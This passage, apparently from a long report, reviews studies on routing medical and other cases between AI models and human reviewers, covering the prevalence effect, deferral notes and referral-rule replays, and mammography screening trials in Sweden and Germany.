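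The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers in ordinary work and 12% in the special session. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that they or their colleagues had missed in the clinic, and at least one of them found each of the other eight. False alarms were somewhat more common in the session (27% against 20%), but that difference could be due to chance.

Prevalence may not account for the whole 18-point gap. The radiologists in the session knew they were in an experiment and that a false alarm would not send a real woman for more tests, which alone could have made them more willing to report a cancer. Evans and colleagues point out that the ideal comparison is impossible, because radiologists would notice at once if half the women in a screening clinic had cancer.

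*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), a Swedish study, shows how much reviewers can change when a list contains many cancers. Three radiologists read old screening mammograms from 379 women with cancer and 379 without as a single list, and the study compared their decisions with the original screening decisions. The radiologists worked in pairs, as in normal screening, first without AI and six weeks later with it.

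| Reading | Cancers found, of 379 | False alarms, of 379 healthy women |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 232 | 6 |
| List with 50% cancers, no AI | 307 | 124 |
| Same list, with the AI's assessment | 284 | 53 |

Without AI, readers of the list detected 75 more cancers and raised 118 more false alarms. Nobody had told them how many cancers to expect, but Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the readers gradually realised there were many. The readers also lacked the women's earlier images and medical histories, which could explain some of the false alarms. They were not the radiologists who had made the original decisions.

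Al-Bazzaz and colleagues warn that the same shift could occur when AI sorts screening images by risk. Readers of the high-risk list would find more cancers and raise more false alarms, while readers of the low-risk list would miss more cancers. Random checks of the answers that a router leaves to the model may have a similar problem. If only one answer in a hundred is wrong, reviewers may overlook some of the errors.

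#### Why the two effects point in opposite directions

Feedback may explain much of the difference in results between the galaxies and the visual searches. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not consistently change. Professionals shifted about as much as novices.

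The shift was larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that no target was there, so people come to expect none. In several earlier experiments that Caruso and colleagues describe, people who sorted items into categories without feedback did the reverse. As one category became rarer, they broadened it to include more items. The galaxy sorters, who also had no feedback, made this kind of error.

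The pooled figures probably overstate the size of the prevalence effect somewhat, though its direction is much less doubtful. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when journals publish mainly striking results, and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

### What reviewers know about the model

What the routing system shows on screen can also affect reviewers. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) showed 198 people 80 wildlife-camera photographs each and asked whether an animal was present. A model had deferred all 80 because its score fell in an uncertain range. Each person saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a note that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's answer, and 20 with both the note and the answer.

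The note alone raised accuracy from 58.4% to 61.9%. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people took it as a sign of difficulty and concentrated harder, though the study did not measure effort. Showing the model's answer lowered average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%.

When people saw only the model's answer, their accuracy on photographs it had misjudged was 41.9%, which is worse than guessing and 8.7 percentage points lower than with no message. On photographs it had judged correctly, their accuracy was 5.1 points higher than with no message. At those rates, showing the answer helps only if the model is right on more than about 63% of the cases in the queue. Bondi and colleagues had chosen the photographs so that the model was right on exactly half.

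Participants also had good reason to trust the model, because it was right on nine of the ten practice photographs. Those who followed it later were relying on accuracy it no longer had. A real router creates the same problem, because it sends reviewers the cases where the model is less accurate than its general reputation suggests.

Volunteers who had labelled photographs from the same project were right about 96% of the time across the whole collection. The experiment used different people and an unusually difficult set of photographs, so the drop to around 60% does not measure the effect of routing. But an organisation that used the 96% in its records to predict accuracy in its review queue would have greatly overestimated it.

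### Cases that suit people

Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) report a much more positive result in *Human-AI Collaboration*. Their 196 participants each named the objects in 20 distorted photographs. One group got photographs chosen at random. Two other groups got photographs that a model had delegated because it predicted that people would do better than it would. Only one of these two groups knew about the delegation.

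| Group | Accuracy | Satisfaction, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random photographs | 67.1% | 3.35 |
| Delegated photographs, people not told | 83.7% | 3.62 |
| Delegated photographs, people told | 84.5% | 3.65 |

The model would have been right on only 60% of the delegated photographs. Dividing the work this way gave 80.0% accuracy overall, compared with 75.8% for the model alone.

Hemmer and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to greater confidence, since people given delegated photographs felt more capable and those who did scored higher. A simpler explanation is that the router picked photographs that people find easy. Easy photographs would raise accuracy, confidence and satisfaction together, and participants rated their confidence only after finishing the task. The experiment shows that a router can find cases that suit people, but it gives little evidence that delegation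 makes anyone better at a given case.

This result also doesn't contradict the benefit that Bondi and colleagues found from telling people about a deferral. With about 65 people in each group, the 0.8-point difference between the last two rows has a margin of error of roughly four points either way, so a true benefit of 3.5 points would fit the data.

### A queue made only of unfamiliar cases

None of these experiments used a novelty score to select cases for review. Their results suggest what might happen with a novelty score, but none of the table's predictions has been tested with one.

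| Basis | Prediction for a queue of unfamiliar cases | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Test-taker's effect | If one class fills the queue and nobody gives feedback, reviewers will assign too many of its cases to the other class | Lay people sorting galaxies |
| Prevalence effect | Reviewers will miss more harmful cases if these are rare in the queue, and raise more false alarms if they are common | Radiologists reading ordinary mammograms |
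| Deferral notes | A note that the case is unfamiliar will make reviewers more accurate | Notes about deferral on uncertain cases |
| Visible model answers | A wrong answer with 98% confidence will mislead reviewers more than a hesitant one | Answers shown without a confidence figure |
| Delegation | Accuracy and satisfaction will fall if people find the unfamiliar cases hard too | Cases chosen because people find them easy |

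The prevalence effect predicts different errors for different kinds of novelty. If the unfamiliar images come from a new mammography machine, about 99% of them will still be healthy, and reviewers will probably miss cancers at about their usual screening rate. When a new fraud ring is making the unfamiliar payments, most of the queue may be fraudulent, and reviewers will start to suspect honest customers whose payments look odd. The novelty score could be the same in both situations. A queue may also shift between mostly harmless and mostly harmful cases within a week, leaving reviewers with expectations that no longer fit.

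The last prediction matters for staffing as well as accuracy. A novelty rule sends cases to people whether or not they are good at them, and people's confidence falls too little on hard cases for them to always notice when a case is beyond their ability. None of these experiments followed people through months of work on a queue of routed cases, so they cannot show how a content moderator, for example, would cope with that work.

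### Remedies in the design of the queue

One remedy is to add cases whose answers the organisation already knows. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* with students who searched for a letter T or O among similar letters. In one experiment, adding 50 known targets to 150 ordinary searches raised detection of the more frequently added letter from 70.5% to 78.9%, counting only the ordinary searches. False alarms stayed below 2%.

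Many countries already require something similar at airports. A system called Threat Image Projection adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags, and screeners learn immediately whether they caught a fake. Airports use it mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance.

Adding known cases to a novelty queue is difficult because they have to resemble the real targets. When every added letter was a T, people found more Ts but no more Os. In another experiment, eye tracking showed that people looked first at items resembling the most frequently added letter. An organisation can add known tumours to a queue of scans from an unfamiliar machine, but it has no examples of a disease or fraud that nobody has identified yet. Adding old examples might even draw attention away from the new kind. Becker and colleagues leave open whether adding a varied set of weapons, for example,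 would help screeners find a type not in the set.

Such remedies have had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task, and that only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, though they also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting known cases did not improve detection beyond what two readers achieved. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes experiments in which people missed fewer targets when they worked in pairs, when each searched for a different type of target, or when they could correct their last answer. Becker and colleagues list several remedies that failed, including forced delays and eye-tracker feedback about unsearched areas, and note that findings on working in pairs conflict.

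Adding ordinary cases can also rebalance a queue, and the galaxy results can be used to estimate how much extra reading this takes. Balancing a queue of 135 smooth galaxies and 15 non-smooth ones would require adding 120 non-smooth ones with known answers. If reviewers then performed as they did in the balanced queue, they would make about 13 or 14 fewer errors on the smooth galaxies and about one more on the others. That is roughly one error avoided for every ten extra readings, about the same rate as sending the unfamiliar cases to review in the example of 10,000. In a cancer queue where most images are healthy, adding more healthy ones would probably make reviewers miss more cancers.

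Telling reviewers what mix of cases to expect would be simpler. Pesenti and colleagues propose warning people that deferred cases may be unevenly distributed, but they have not tested this. A warning may not be enough, since *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* notes that expectations from instructions and from experience affect searches differently.

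Feedback on ordinary cases with rare targets can make people miss more of them, because it repeatedly confirms that nothing is there. Feedback on known targets ensures that people see what they missed. In the letter searches, known targets helped even without feedback, but only for the letter that appeared among them most often. The right answer for an unfamiliar case may take months to arrive, so most feedback would have to come from known cases.

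Whether to hide the model's answer depends on which errors occur in the queue. Hiding it was better for the wildlife photographs. For the radiologists with the cancer-heavy list, seeing the AI's assessment led to 71 fewer false alarms but also a net 23 more missed cancers, because the AI's threshold suited ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. In the example of 10,000 cases, the model is right on 70% of the 300 unfamiliar ones, just above the 63% at which the wildlife results would favour showing its answer. An organisation would need to test both showing and hiding the answer on its own queue, and repeat the test when the source of the unfamiliar cases changes.

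## Replays of past medical images under different referral rules

A hospital can test a routing rule on old cases before any patient depends on it. Researchers run the AI on images that radiologists have already read and whose outcomes are now known. They use the radiologist's recorded reading for each case the rule sends to a person, and the AI's answer for the rest. They then count the cancers found, the false alarms and the images that a person had to read. Such a replay is more realistic than the benchmarks of confidence and novelty scores because it includes the reviewers' own mistakes.

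### What a replay can count

A simple example in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) used 114,229 mammograms from one Californian centre, including 864 from women who had breast cancer within a year. The open-source model Mirai gave each mammogram a risk score, and under the rule, radiologists would read only those that scored above a threshold.

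| | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms that nobody would read | 41,127 (36%) | 85,220 (75%) |
| Cancers among them | 49 | 223 |
| Cancers among them that radiologists had caught | 30 | 141 |
| False alarms avoided | 2,444 | 5,803 |
| Cancers that radiologists had missed among the rest | 129 | 66 |

It is fairer to the AI to count only the cancers that radiologists had caught in the recorded readings. At the higher threshold, the rule dismisses 223 women with cancer, but radiologists had also missed 82 of them, so the rule adds 141 missed cancers.

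A replay can't show how radiologists would have read the remaining mammograms under the new rule, because they never worked under it. At the higher threshold, 2.2% of those mammograms come from women with cancer, compared with 0.76% of the full set. The experiments on prevalence suggest that radiologists would then find more cancers and raise more false alarms. Bernstein and colleagues therefore tried assuming that radiologists would find 30% of the cancers they had missed in the mammograms they still read. That would more than replace the 30 cancers lost at the lower threshold, but would recover only about 20 of the 141 lost at the higher one.

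The 30% is illustrative, but the break-even points don't depend on it. Radiologists would have to find 23% of the cancers they had previously missed to make up for the lower threshold. They couldn't make up for the higher threshold, because finding all 66 would still leave 75 more missed cancers than before.

Most replays assume that readers would not change how they read images. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) points out that, under this assumption, a rule that only removes cases can lower the numbers of cancers found and false alarms but cannot raise them. In practice, radiologists might respond to having fewer false alarms by recalling women more readily. The paper shows that the AI and radiologists together could then find more cancers at the same false-alarm rate, even if the AI is less accurate than the radiologists. Allegretto's *Mammography AI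 approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a live study in which detection and recall both rose by about 15% when AI excluded low-risk mammograms. A replay of exclusion alone that assumed fixed readers could not have predicted these increases.

The known outcomes also depend partly on the old decisions. If the AI flags a woman whom nobody recalled at the time, the replay counts the flag as a false alarm unless she was diagnosed with cancer during follow-up. With only a year of follow-up, some cancers that the AI caught early will probably be counted as false alarms.

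Replays can test several rules on the same records. *AI enhanced diagnostic accuracy and workload reduction in hepatocellular carcinoma screening* simulated four ways of dividing liver ultrasound images between AI and radiologists. In the best one, radiologists checked the images where the AI found no lesion or no reason for recall, and their workload fell by 54.5%. This is close to a stakes rule, since a missed cancer does more harm than a false alarm.

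### A confidence rule on Dutch mammograms

Sarah Verboom and colleagues replayed a confidence rule on past mammograms in a study published in *Radiology* in August 2025. They used 41,469 screening exams from 15,522 women in Utrecht, according to RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025). The exams included 332 cancers found by screening and 34 interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds.

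The AI finds suspicious regions in an exam, estimates the probability that each is malignant, and combines the results into a score from 1 to 100 for the whole exam. It also estimates its uncertainty. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, two radiologists read the exam as usual. Otherwise the AI decides alone whether to recall the woman. Verboom and colleagues chose the thresholds using exams from half of the women and tested them on exams from the other half.

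They tried eight uncertainty measures, of which three allowed the AI to take over some exams without worse results, according to *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy*. The best was the entropy of the average malignancy probability for the most suspicious region. For a probability p, entropy is

−p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Entropy equals 1 when p is 50% and about 0.47 when p is 10% or 90%. With only two possible answers, it ranks cases in the same order as ordinary confidence, so the rule is a confidence rule applied to one region of the image.

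| Strategy | Exams that radiologists read | Cancers found per 1,000 | Women recalled per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard double reading | 100% | 6.7 | 23.9 |
| Routing by confidence | 61.9% | 6.6 | 23.7 |
| Routing by the risk score alone | 91.1% | similar | similar |
| AI alone | none | similar | 52.8 |

The rule worked because the AI was more accurate when it was certain. Its AUC (another name for AUROC, here measuring how well it told cancers from healthy exams) was 0.96 on certain exams and 0.87 on uncertain ones. On the certain exams, the AI found 85.4% of the cancers and double reading found 88.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the uncertain exams, the AI found fewer cancers than the radiologists did at the same false-alarm rate. The reviewers therefore had an advantage over the AI on the cases the rule sent them, as theory requires.

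The comparison with the risk score is harder to interpret because the risk rule sent all the highest-scoring exams to radiologists, while the confidence rule also let the AI recall women on its own. Those recalls made up 19% of the total, and some could have found cancers that radiologists had missed, offsetting cancers that the AI dismissed. Part of the gap between 61.9% and 91.1% may therefore come from automating recalls rather than from measuring uncertainty.

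Most women want at least one radiologist to look at their mammogram, and Verboom suggested having radiologists check the AI's recalls. This would add little work, because the AI would recall only four or five exams per 1,000 (19% of 23.7). Checking its dismissals would add much more, since they make up nearly all of the exams that the AI would decide.

Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to have an uncertain result. Dense tissue looks white on a mammogram, as tumours do, so these are mostly familiar but ambiguous cases, which a confidence rule handles well. Cancer was about as common in the uncertain exams (8.6 per 1,000) as in the certain ones (9.8). Radiologists would therefore see roughly the usual share of cancers, which makes the prevalence effect less of a concern here than in the Californian replay. The images they read would still be harder on average and may take longer,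 so reading 38% fewer exams may reduce their work by less than 38%.

Verboom told AJMC (2025) that the numbers probably wouldn't carry over to other countries, partly because a single radiologist reads most exams in the United States. All the images also came from one screening unit and one make of machine, so the replay contained little novelty and didn't test the rule on images from an unfamiliar machine.

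#### The cancer that the AI dismissed with confidence

The confidence rule would have missed one cancer that screening had found. The patient, a 52-year-old woman, had calcifications, small deposits of calcium, in her right breast. The first radiologist rated the breast as normal, the second rated it as suspicious, and arbitration led to her recall. She had ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer that has not spread beyond the milk ducts.

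The AI gave her exam a score of 30 and an uncertainty of 0.57, which corresponds to a probability of about 13% for the most suspicious region. The rule treated this as a confident "normal". The AI would also have dismissed two invasive cancers, with scores of 40 and 44, but the rule sent both exams to radiologists because their uncertainties were 0.86 and 0.98.

A stricter threshold would have caught this cancer, but it would also have sent radiologists every other exam with an uncertainty of 0.57 or more. It still would not have caught any cancer that the AI missed with more confidence. The AI's output does not distinguish a confident error from the many correct answers with the same score.

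A novelty score might not have helped, because calcifications are common in breast screening and the training data probably contained many. A single human reader would not have been a reliable safeguard either, since the first radiologist also saw nothing wrong. A random check of 5% of the AI's dismissals would have had a 5% chance of including her.

One such case is too few to estimate how often this happens. The exams the AI decided in the test half contained only about 77 cancers, including interval cancers, so the true rate of confident misses could easily be several times higher. The replay also provides little evidence about confident dismissals of cancers that the radiologists missed too.

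### Earlier replays of confidence rules

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a similar idea, which they called decision referral, with nearly 1.2 million German mammography exams. They used most of the exams to develop the AI. Exams that the AI scores below one threshold count as normal, those above a second threshold count as suspicious, and a radiologist reads the rest. The table gives results for 82,851 exams at two screening sites that had supplied no training data. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that a strategy finds, and specificity is the share of healthy women it correctly clears.

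| Strategy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Exams that the AI dismisses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | none |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral, main settings | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Decision referral, fewer dismissals and fewer alarms | 89.6% | 94.0% | 44.5% |
| Decision referral, more dismissals and fewer alarms | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |

The AI was less accurate than a radiologist overall, but dividing the exams between them was more accurate than using either alone. The AI's AUC was 0.951 on all exams and 0.982 on those where it was confident, and on the confident ones it did better than the radiologists. It also confidently flagged cancers that one of the two original readers had missed.

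All the cancers in the study were ones that screening had found. This favours the radiologists because the AI got no credit for any that both readers had missed, but it also favours the AI by leaving out cancers that it and both readers missed. The main comparison is with a single reader, although the German programme uses two. Vara, the company that developed the AI, paid for the study.

In the product that Leibig and colleagues describe, a radiologist would see the AI's answer as a pre-filled normal report or a warning, and could overrule it. For the replay, they assumed that the radiologist would always accept the AI's answer, and they argue that correcting its mistakes could only improve the results. But radiologists might also reject correct warnings, and the replay cannot measure how often they would.

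#### Estimating who is more likely to be right

Both of these rules use thresholds without directly estimating the reviewer's accuracy. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues added that estimate in a system called CoDoC, described in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2022; final version in *Nature Medicine*, 2023). CoDoC is a simple form of learning to defer. It works with any existing diagnostic AI because all it needs from the AI is a score.

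To set up CoDoC, a hospital collects past cases with the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the true outcome. CoDoC estimates how accurate the AI and the clinicians are at each score, and defers to the clinicians where they do better. Because cancers are rare, the raw estimates would vary widely from one score to the next, so CoDoC smooths them by also counting each case towards neighbouring scores. This method gave almost the same results as searching for the best thresholds when there were plenty of past cases, and better results when data were scarce.

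The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. The long follow-up partly explains why all the sensitivities are low.

| Strategy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Double reading with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to raise fewer false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

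In the last row, human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman, and recalls fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000. The third row is less clearly an improvement. Its specificity was one percentage point lower than the comparison, within the five points that Dvijotham and colleagues allowed for "non-inferior" results. That means about ten more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women, but also 34 more detections per 1,000 cancers.

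They also tested five commercial AI systems on chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, using half for tuning and half for testing. The systems had to decide who needed a laboratory test for tuberculosis. Deferring some cases to radiologists improved specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points for three of the systems, with radiologists reading the X-rays of roughly one in every three or four people. It didn't help the two most accurate systems.

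To find out whether a better confidence rule would have helped those two, Dvijotham and colleagues tuned CoDoC on the test cases themselves and allowed it up to ten ranges of scores in which to defer. Even with this advantage, it hardly improved on the AI alone. No rule that uses only those scores could have done much better on these X-rays, however much data it had. A rule that used other information, such as a novelty score, might still have found cases where the radiologists were right and the AI was wrong, but they did not test one.

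### Counting doctors' mistakes on the cases they receive

In a 2024 conference paper, *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, Konuk, Welch and colleagues counted the doctors' errors as well as the AI's. Their data came from 3,652 patients with ovarian tumours at 20 centres in eight countries. Tissue analysis had established whether each tumour was cancerous. About 14 doctors from a pool of 66 had assessed each patient's ultrasound images, which gave a much better estimate of human accuracy than one or two readings can.

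The doctors also made more errors when the AI was less certain, but their accuracy fell less than the AI's. They were more accurate than the AI only when its certainty was below some level. Referring the cases below that level reduced total errors, but referring more increased them. These results from real doctors match the pattern in the invented example of 10,000 cases, where errors were lowest when reviewers decided 900.

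The best share of cases to refer to doctors depended heavily on the model. One did best when doctors took 40%, and another when they took only 5%. No certainty measure was clearly superior, and plain softmax confidence performed well. These details are uncertain because the main test had only 278 patients. Konuk and colleagues also picked the best certainty measure for each model after seeing the results, which makes the combined systems look somewhat better than they would in use.

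### Unfamiliar hospitals and machines

In some of these replays, the AI handled images from hospitals or machines that were missing from its training data, which is a simple kind of novelty. The obvious novelty rule would send every image from a new hospital to a doctor. The replays can test that rule without a novelty score, since its result is the doctors' own record.

Konuk and colleagues held out two hospitals in one test and 15 types of ultrasound device in another. The AI alone did better than the doctors on images from familiar sources, but not on images from unfamiliar ones. This supports the premise of novelty routing that doctors do better relative to the AI on unfamiliar cases.

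But even for the unfamiliar devices, routing by certainty worked better than sending every case to doctors. It gave an F1 score about 4% higher than either the doctors or the AI achieved alone, and took 75% less of the doctors' time. (F1 combines the share of cancers found with the share of alarms that were correct.) The benefit may be overstated, again because Konuk and colleagues used the settings that worked best in hindsight.

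CoDoC gave a similar result at an American screening centre that was new to one of the mammography systems, where the AI was less accurate than at its original sites. After tuning on 8,783 local exams, CoDoC had a specificity 3.2 points higher than the centre's radiologists at a comparable sensitivity, even though the radiologists could also look at three-dimensional images. It needed 55% fewer readings.

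These results favour confidence over a blanket novelty rule, but only once a hospital has local cases to tune on. Konuk and colleagues warn that a threshold set at the old hospitals may not suit a new one, and their systems needed more help from doctors in unfamiliar settings. A hospital has no local outcomes on its first day with a new machine, so it is reasonable to have people read everything for a while. Once the outcomes are known, those readings can supply the data for a confidence rule.

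This kind of novelty affects a whole batch of images, and the hospital knows about it in advance. But when a single patient has an unusual disease, nobody has labelled the case as new. Novelty scores are meant to find such patients.

### Skin conditions that the AI has never seen

Dermatology has many such patients. Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, started with 14,427 cases from clinics in California and Hawaii. A model can learn the 26 most common skin conditions, which make up nearly 80% of the cases. The rest involve 199 conditions, some with only a single case. Roy and colleagues used 68 of these conditions to train the models, 66 to adjust them, and the other 65 to test whether they could flag a condition they had never seen.

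Roy and colleagues gave each of the 68 rare conditions its own class instead of training the model with a single "anything else" class. They also rewarded the model for assigning a rare condition to any of the rare classes, even the wrong one. The novelty score is the total probability the model assigns to the rare classes. A new disease can therefore score high without closely resembling any one rare condition, as long as the model spreads enough probability across the group.

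The table shows how well each score told unseen conditions from common ones.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.681 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.721 |
| One extra class for rare conditions | 0.756 |
| 68 extra classes | 0.794 |
| Five models combined, each with 68 extra classes | 0.830 |

Confidence did better than feature distance even though the test was about novelty. Roy and colleagues think distance failed because some of the common conditions had too few cases to define a proper cluster. Training on rare conditions helped more, with AUROC rising from 0.731 with 17 conditions to 0.794 with 68. A hospital that wants to detect unknown diseases would therefore benefit from collecting cases of as many known rare diseases as it can.

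The study assigned penalties to the possible outcomes rather than measuring what dermatologists would do with the flagged cases. A dermatologist checked that the penalties were reasonable. The penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.5 for declining to diagnose a common condition, and 0 for declining to diagnose an unseen one. The zero penalty assumes that the patient then gets the right diagnosis at no further penalty, as does the theory of novelty rejection. With these penalties, the best threshold flagged 92% of the unseen conditions.

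That threshold also depends on an unusual mix of patients. Unseen conditions made up 44% of the test cases, about twice the share of rare conditions in the full dataset. If unseen conditions were less common, flagging so many patients would be harder to justify, because a larger share of those flagged would have ordinary conditions.

In this dataset, the correct answer is the combined opinion of several dermatologists, so measuring dermatologists' accuracy on the flagged patients would require independent evidence, such as biopsies.

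### Novelty checks in recent imaging systems

Developers continue to add novelty checks to medical AI. *Analysis of Invasive Breast Cancer in Mammograms Using YOLO* (2025) describes a system that rejects images that do not look like suitable mammograms before they reach its tumour detector. This may prevent a misleading answer, but the patient still needs a diagnosis, and the benefit of the check depends on who reads her image next.

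*Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness*, from January 2026, adds a check based on four scores, including confidence and Mahalanobis distance, to a chest X-ray model. One of its examples is a limb X-ray uploaded by mistake. A reviewer would recognise that error at once, so the reviewer has a large advantage over the model, but such mistakes may be too rare to affect the overall error rate much.

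Detection results vary greatly with the type of novelty. *Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Shifts in Chest X-ray Imaging* reports an AUROC of only 0.529 for softmax confidence on COVID-19 datasets, hardly better than chance. It reports 0.807 for Mahalanobis distance, but on a different dataset, so the two figures can't be used to tell which score is better.

*Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Imaging via Mamba State Space Models* (June 2026) compares two scores, confidence and a measure of the model's ignorance, on the same images. The model was trained to recognise organs in CT scans, and the paper tests whether each score can detect pictures of skin and slides of tissue. The ignorance measure detected the skin pictures very well (AUROC 0.978) and the tissue slides less well (0.733). Confidence did better than the ignorance measure on the slides but worse on the skin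 pictures. Neither test is much like a hospital's problem, because a simple check of the file's origin would keep both kinds of image out of a CT queue.

These figures all measure how often a score flags an unusual image, not whether a radiologist or pathologist would then read it more accurately than the AI. A limited search found no study that routed the same patients by confidence and by novelty and then counted the reviewers' errors under each rule.

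The ovarian ultrasound data would suit such a comparison well. Researchers could compute a novelty score for each patient, refer equal numbers of patients by novelty and by certainty, and use the doctors' recorded assessments to count the errors that remain under each rule. With about 14 assessments per patient, they could also check whether doctors are less accurate on the patients with the highest novelty scores. The records for tuning CoDoC would not be enough, because they contain only a score, a decision and an outcome for each case, and computing a novelty score requires the image.

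## Trials and live screening programmes

In a live study, unlike a replay, radiologists see the AI's decisions and may read images differently because of them. Live studies also record real workloads and, after a few years, show which cancers the programme missed. The largest so far are in breast screening.

### One reader or two in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial compared standard double reading with a system that uses AI to choose between one reader and two. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025) that 105,934 women were randomly assigned to the two systems between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, the commercial program Transpara gave each exam a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read exams that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

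Radiologists saw the program's score before they read the exam. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were instructed to look at the images without the marks first. The program flagged roughly the top 1% of exams as extra high risk. Radiologists were supposed to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they did not recall 61% of them.

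*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, breaks down the results for the first 39,996 women in the AI group.

| Risk score | Share of exams | Readers | Cancers found per 1,000 exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 76% | one | 0.2 |
| 8 or 9 | 16% | one | 4.7 |
| 10 | 7% | two | 72.3 |
| No score | 0.8% | two, without AI | 0 |

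The score was therefore very good at identifying exams that needed a second reader. In January 2026, Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues published the final results for the whole trial, including interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
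|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found by screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. Interval cancers were 12% less common, but the margin of error runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did, but it doesn't show that AI prevents interval cancers.

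The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because most of it comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening in the AI group. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The rates above imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. With 93 interval cancers, the AI group's sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

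Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of cancers, yet the AI group had 65 more in total. Some of the difference may be chance. The rest would be cancers that, without AI, would have surfaced later or never. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest grade of in situ cancer, the kind least likely to do harm. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade 1, the least aggressive grade. Later screening rounds should show how many of the extra cancers were ones that would have surfaced later.

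#### What the routing rule contributed

The trial tested routing, marks and visible scores together, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from routing. Removing a second reader doesn't in itself increase cancer detection. Lång and colleagues cite an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. The extra detections probably came from the marks and the visible scores.

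Lång and colleagues deliberately showed readers the scores, hoping to exploit the prevalence effect so that readers would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk exams and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. The totals are consistent with this, but every reader in the AI group saw the scores, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of showing them.

The 44% reduction is in the number of readings, and nobody measured the hours. Most of the eliminated readings were second readings of exams with low or medium scores. These are probably quicker than average, so the reduction in hours may be smaller than 44%. Some of the reduction also depends on having experienced radiologists, because only those with more than two years in breast imaging could read exams alone.

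### Labels and alerts in Germany

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Vara, the company behind the earlier German replay of decision referral, supplied the software and employs some of the study's authors.

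When the AI rates an exam as clearly unsuspicious, it tags the exam "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. This happened for 57% of exams. For the 1.5% it rates most suspicious, it waits until the radiologist has finished. If the radiologist saw nothing wrong, an alert called the safety net marks the suspicious area and prompts the radiologist to reconsider. Exams in between get no message.

Two radiologists still read every exam, so the software didn't decide which exams went to people, but it did affect how long they spent on them. Radiologists using the software spent a mean of 39 seconds on exams tagged normal and 67 seconds on all others.

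#### Groups that nobody randomised

Radiologists chose, exam by exam, whether to use the AI-supported viewer, and an exam counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used it. Some radiologists read the exams the AI had tagged as normal in that viewer and then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because the new viewer at first lacked a zoom function they wanted. That put more of the suspicious exams in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues learned of this while still collecting data and changed their analysis plan.

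Their correction estimates how likely each exam was to end up in the AI group, given who read it and whether the AI had tagged it as normal. It then gives the most weight to exams that could easily have ended up in either group. The table shows how much the correction matters.

| Per 1,000 women | AI, uncorrected | No AI, uncorrected | AI, corrected | No AI, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
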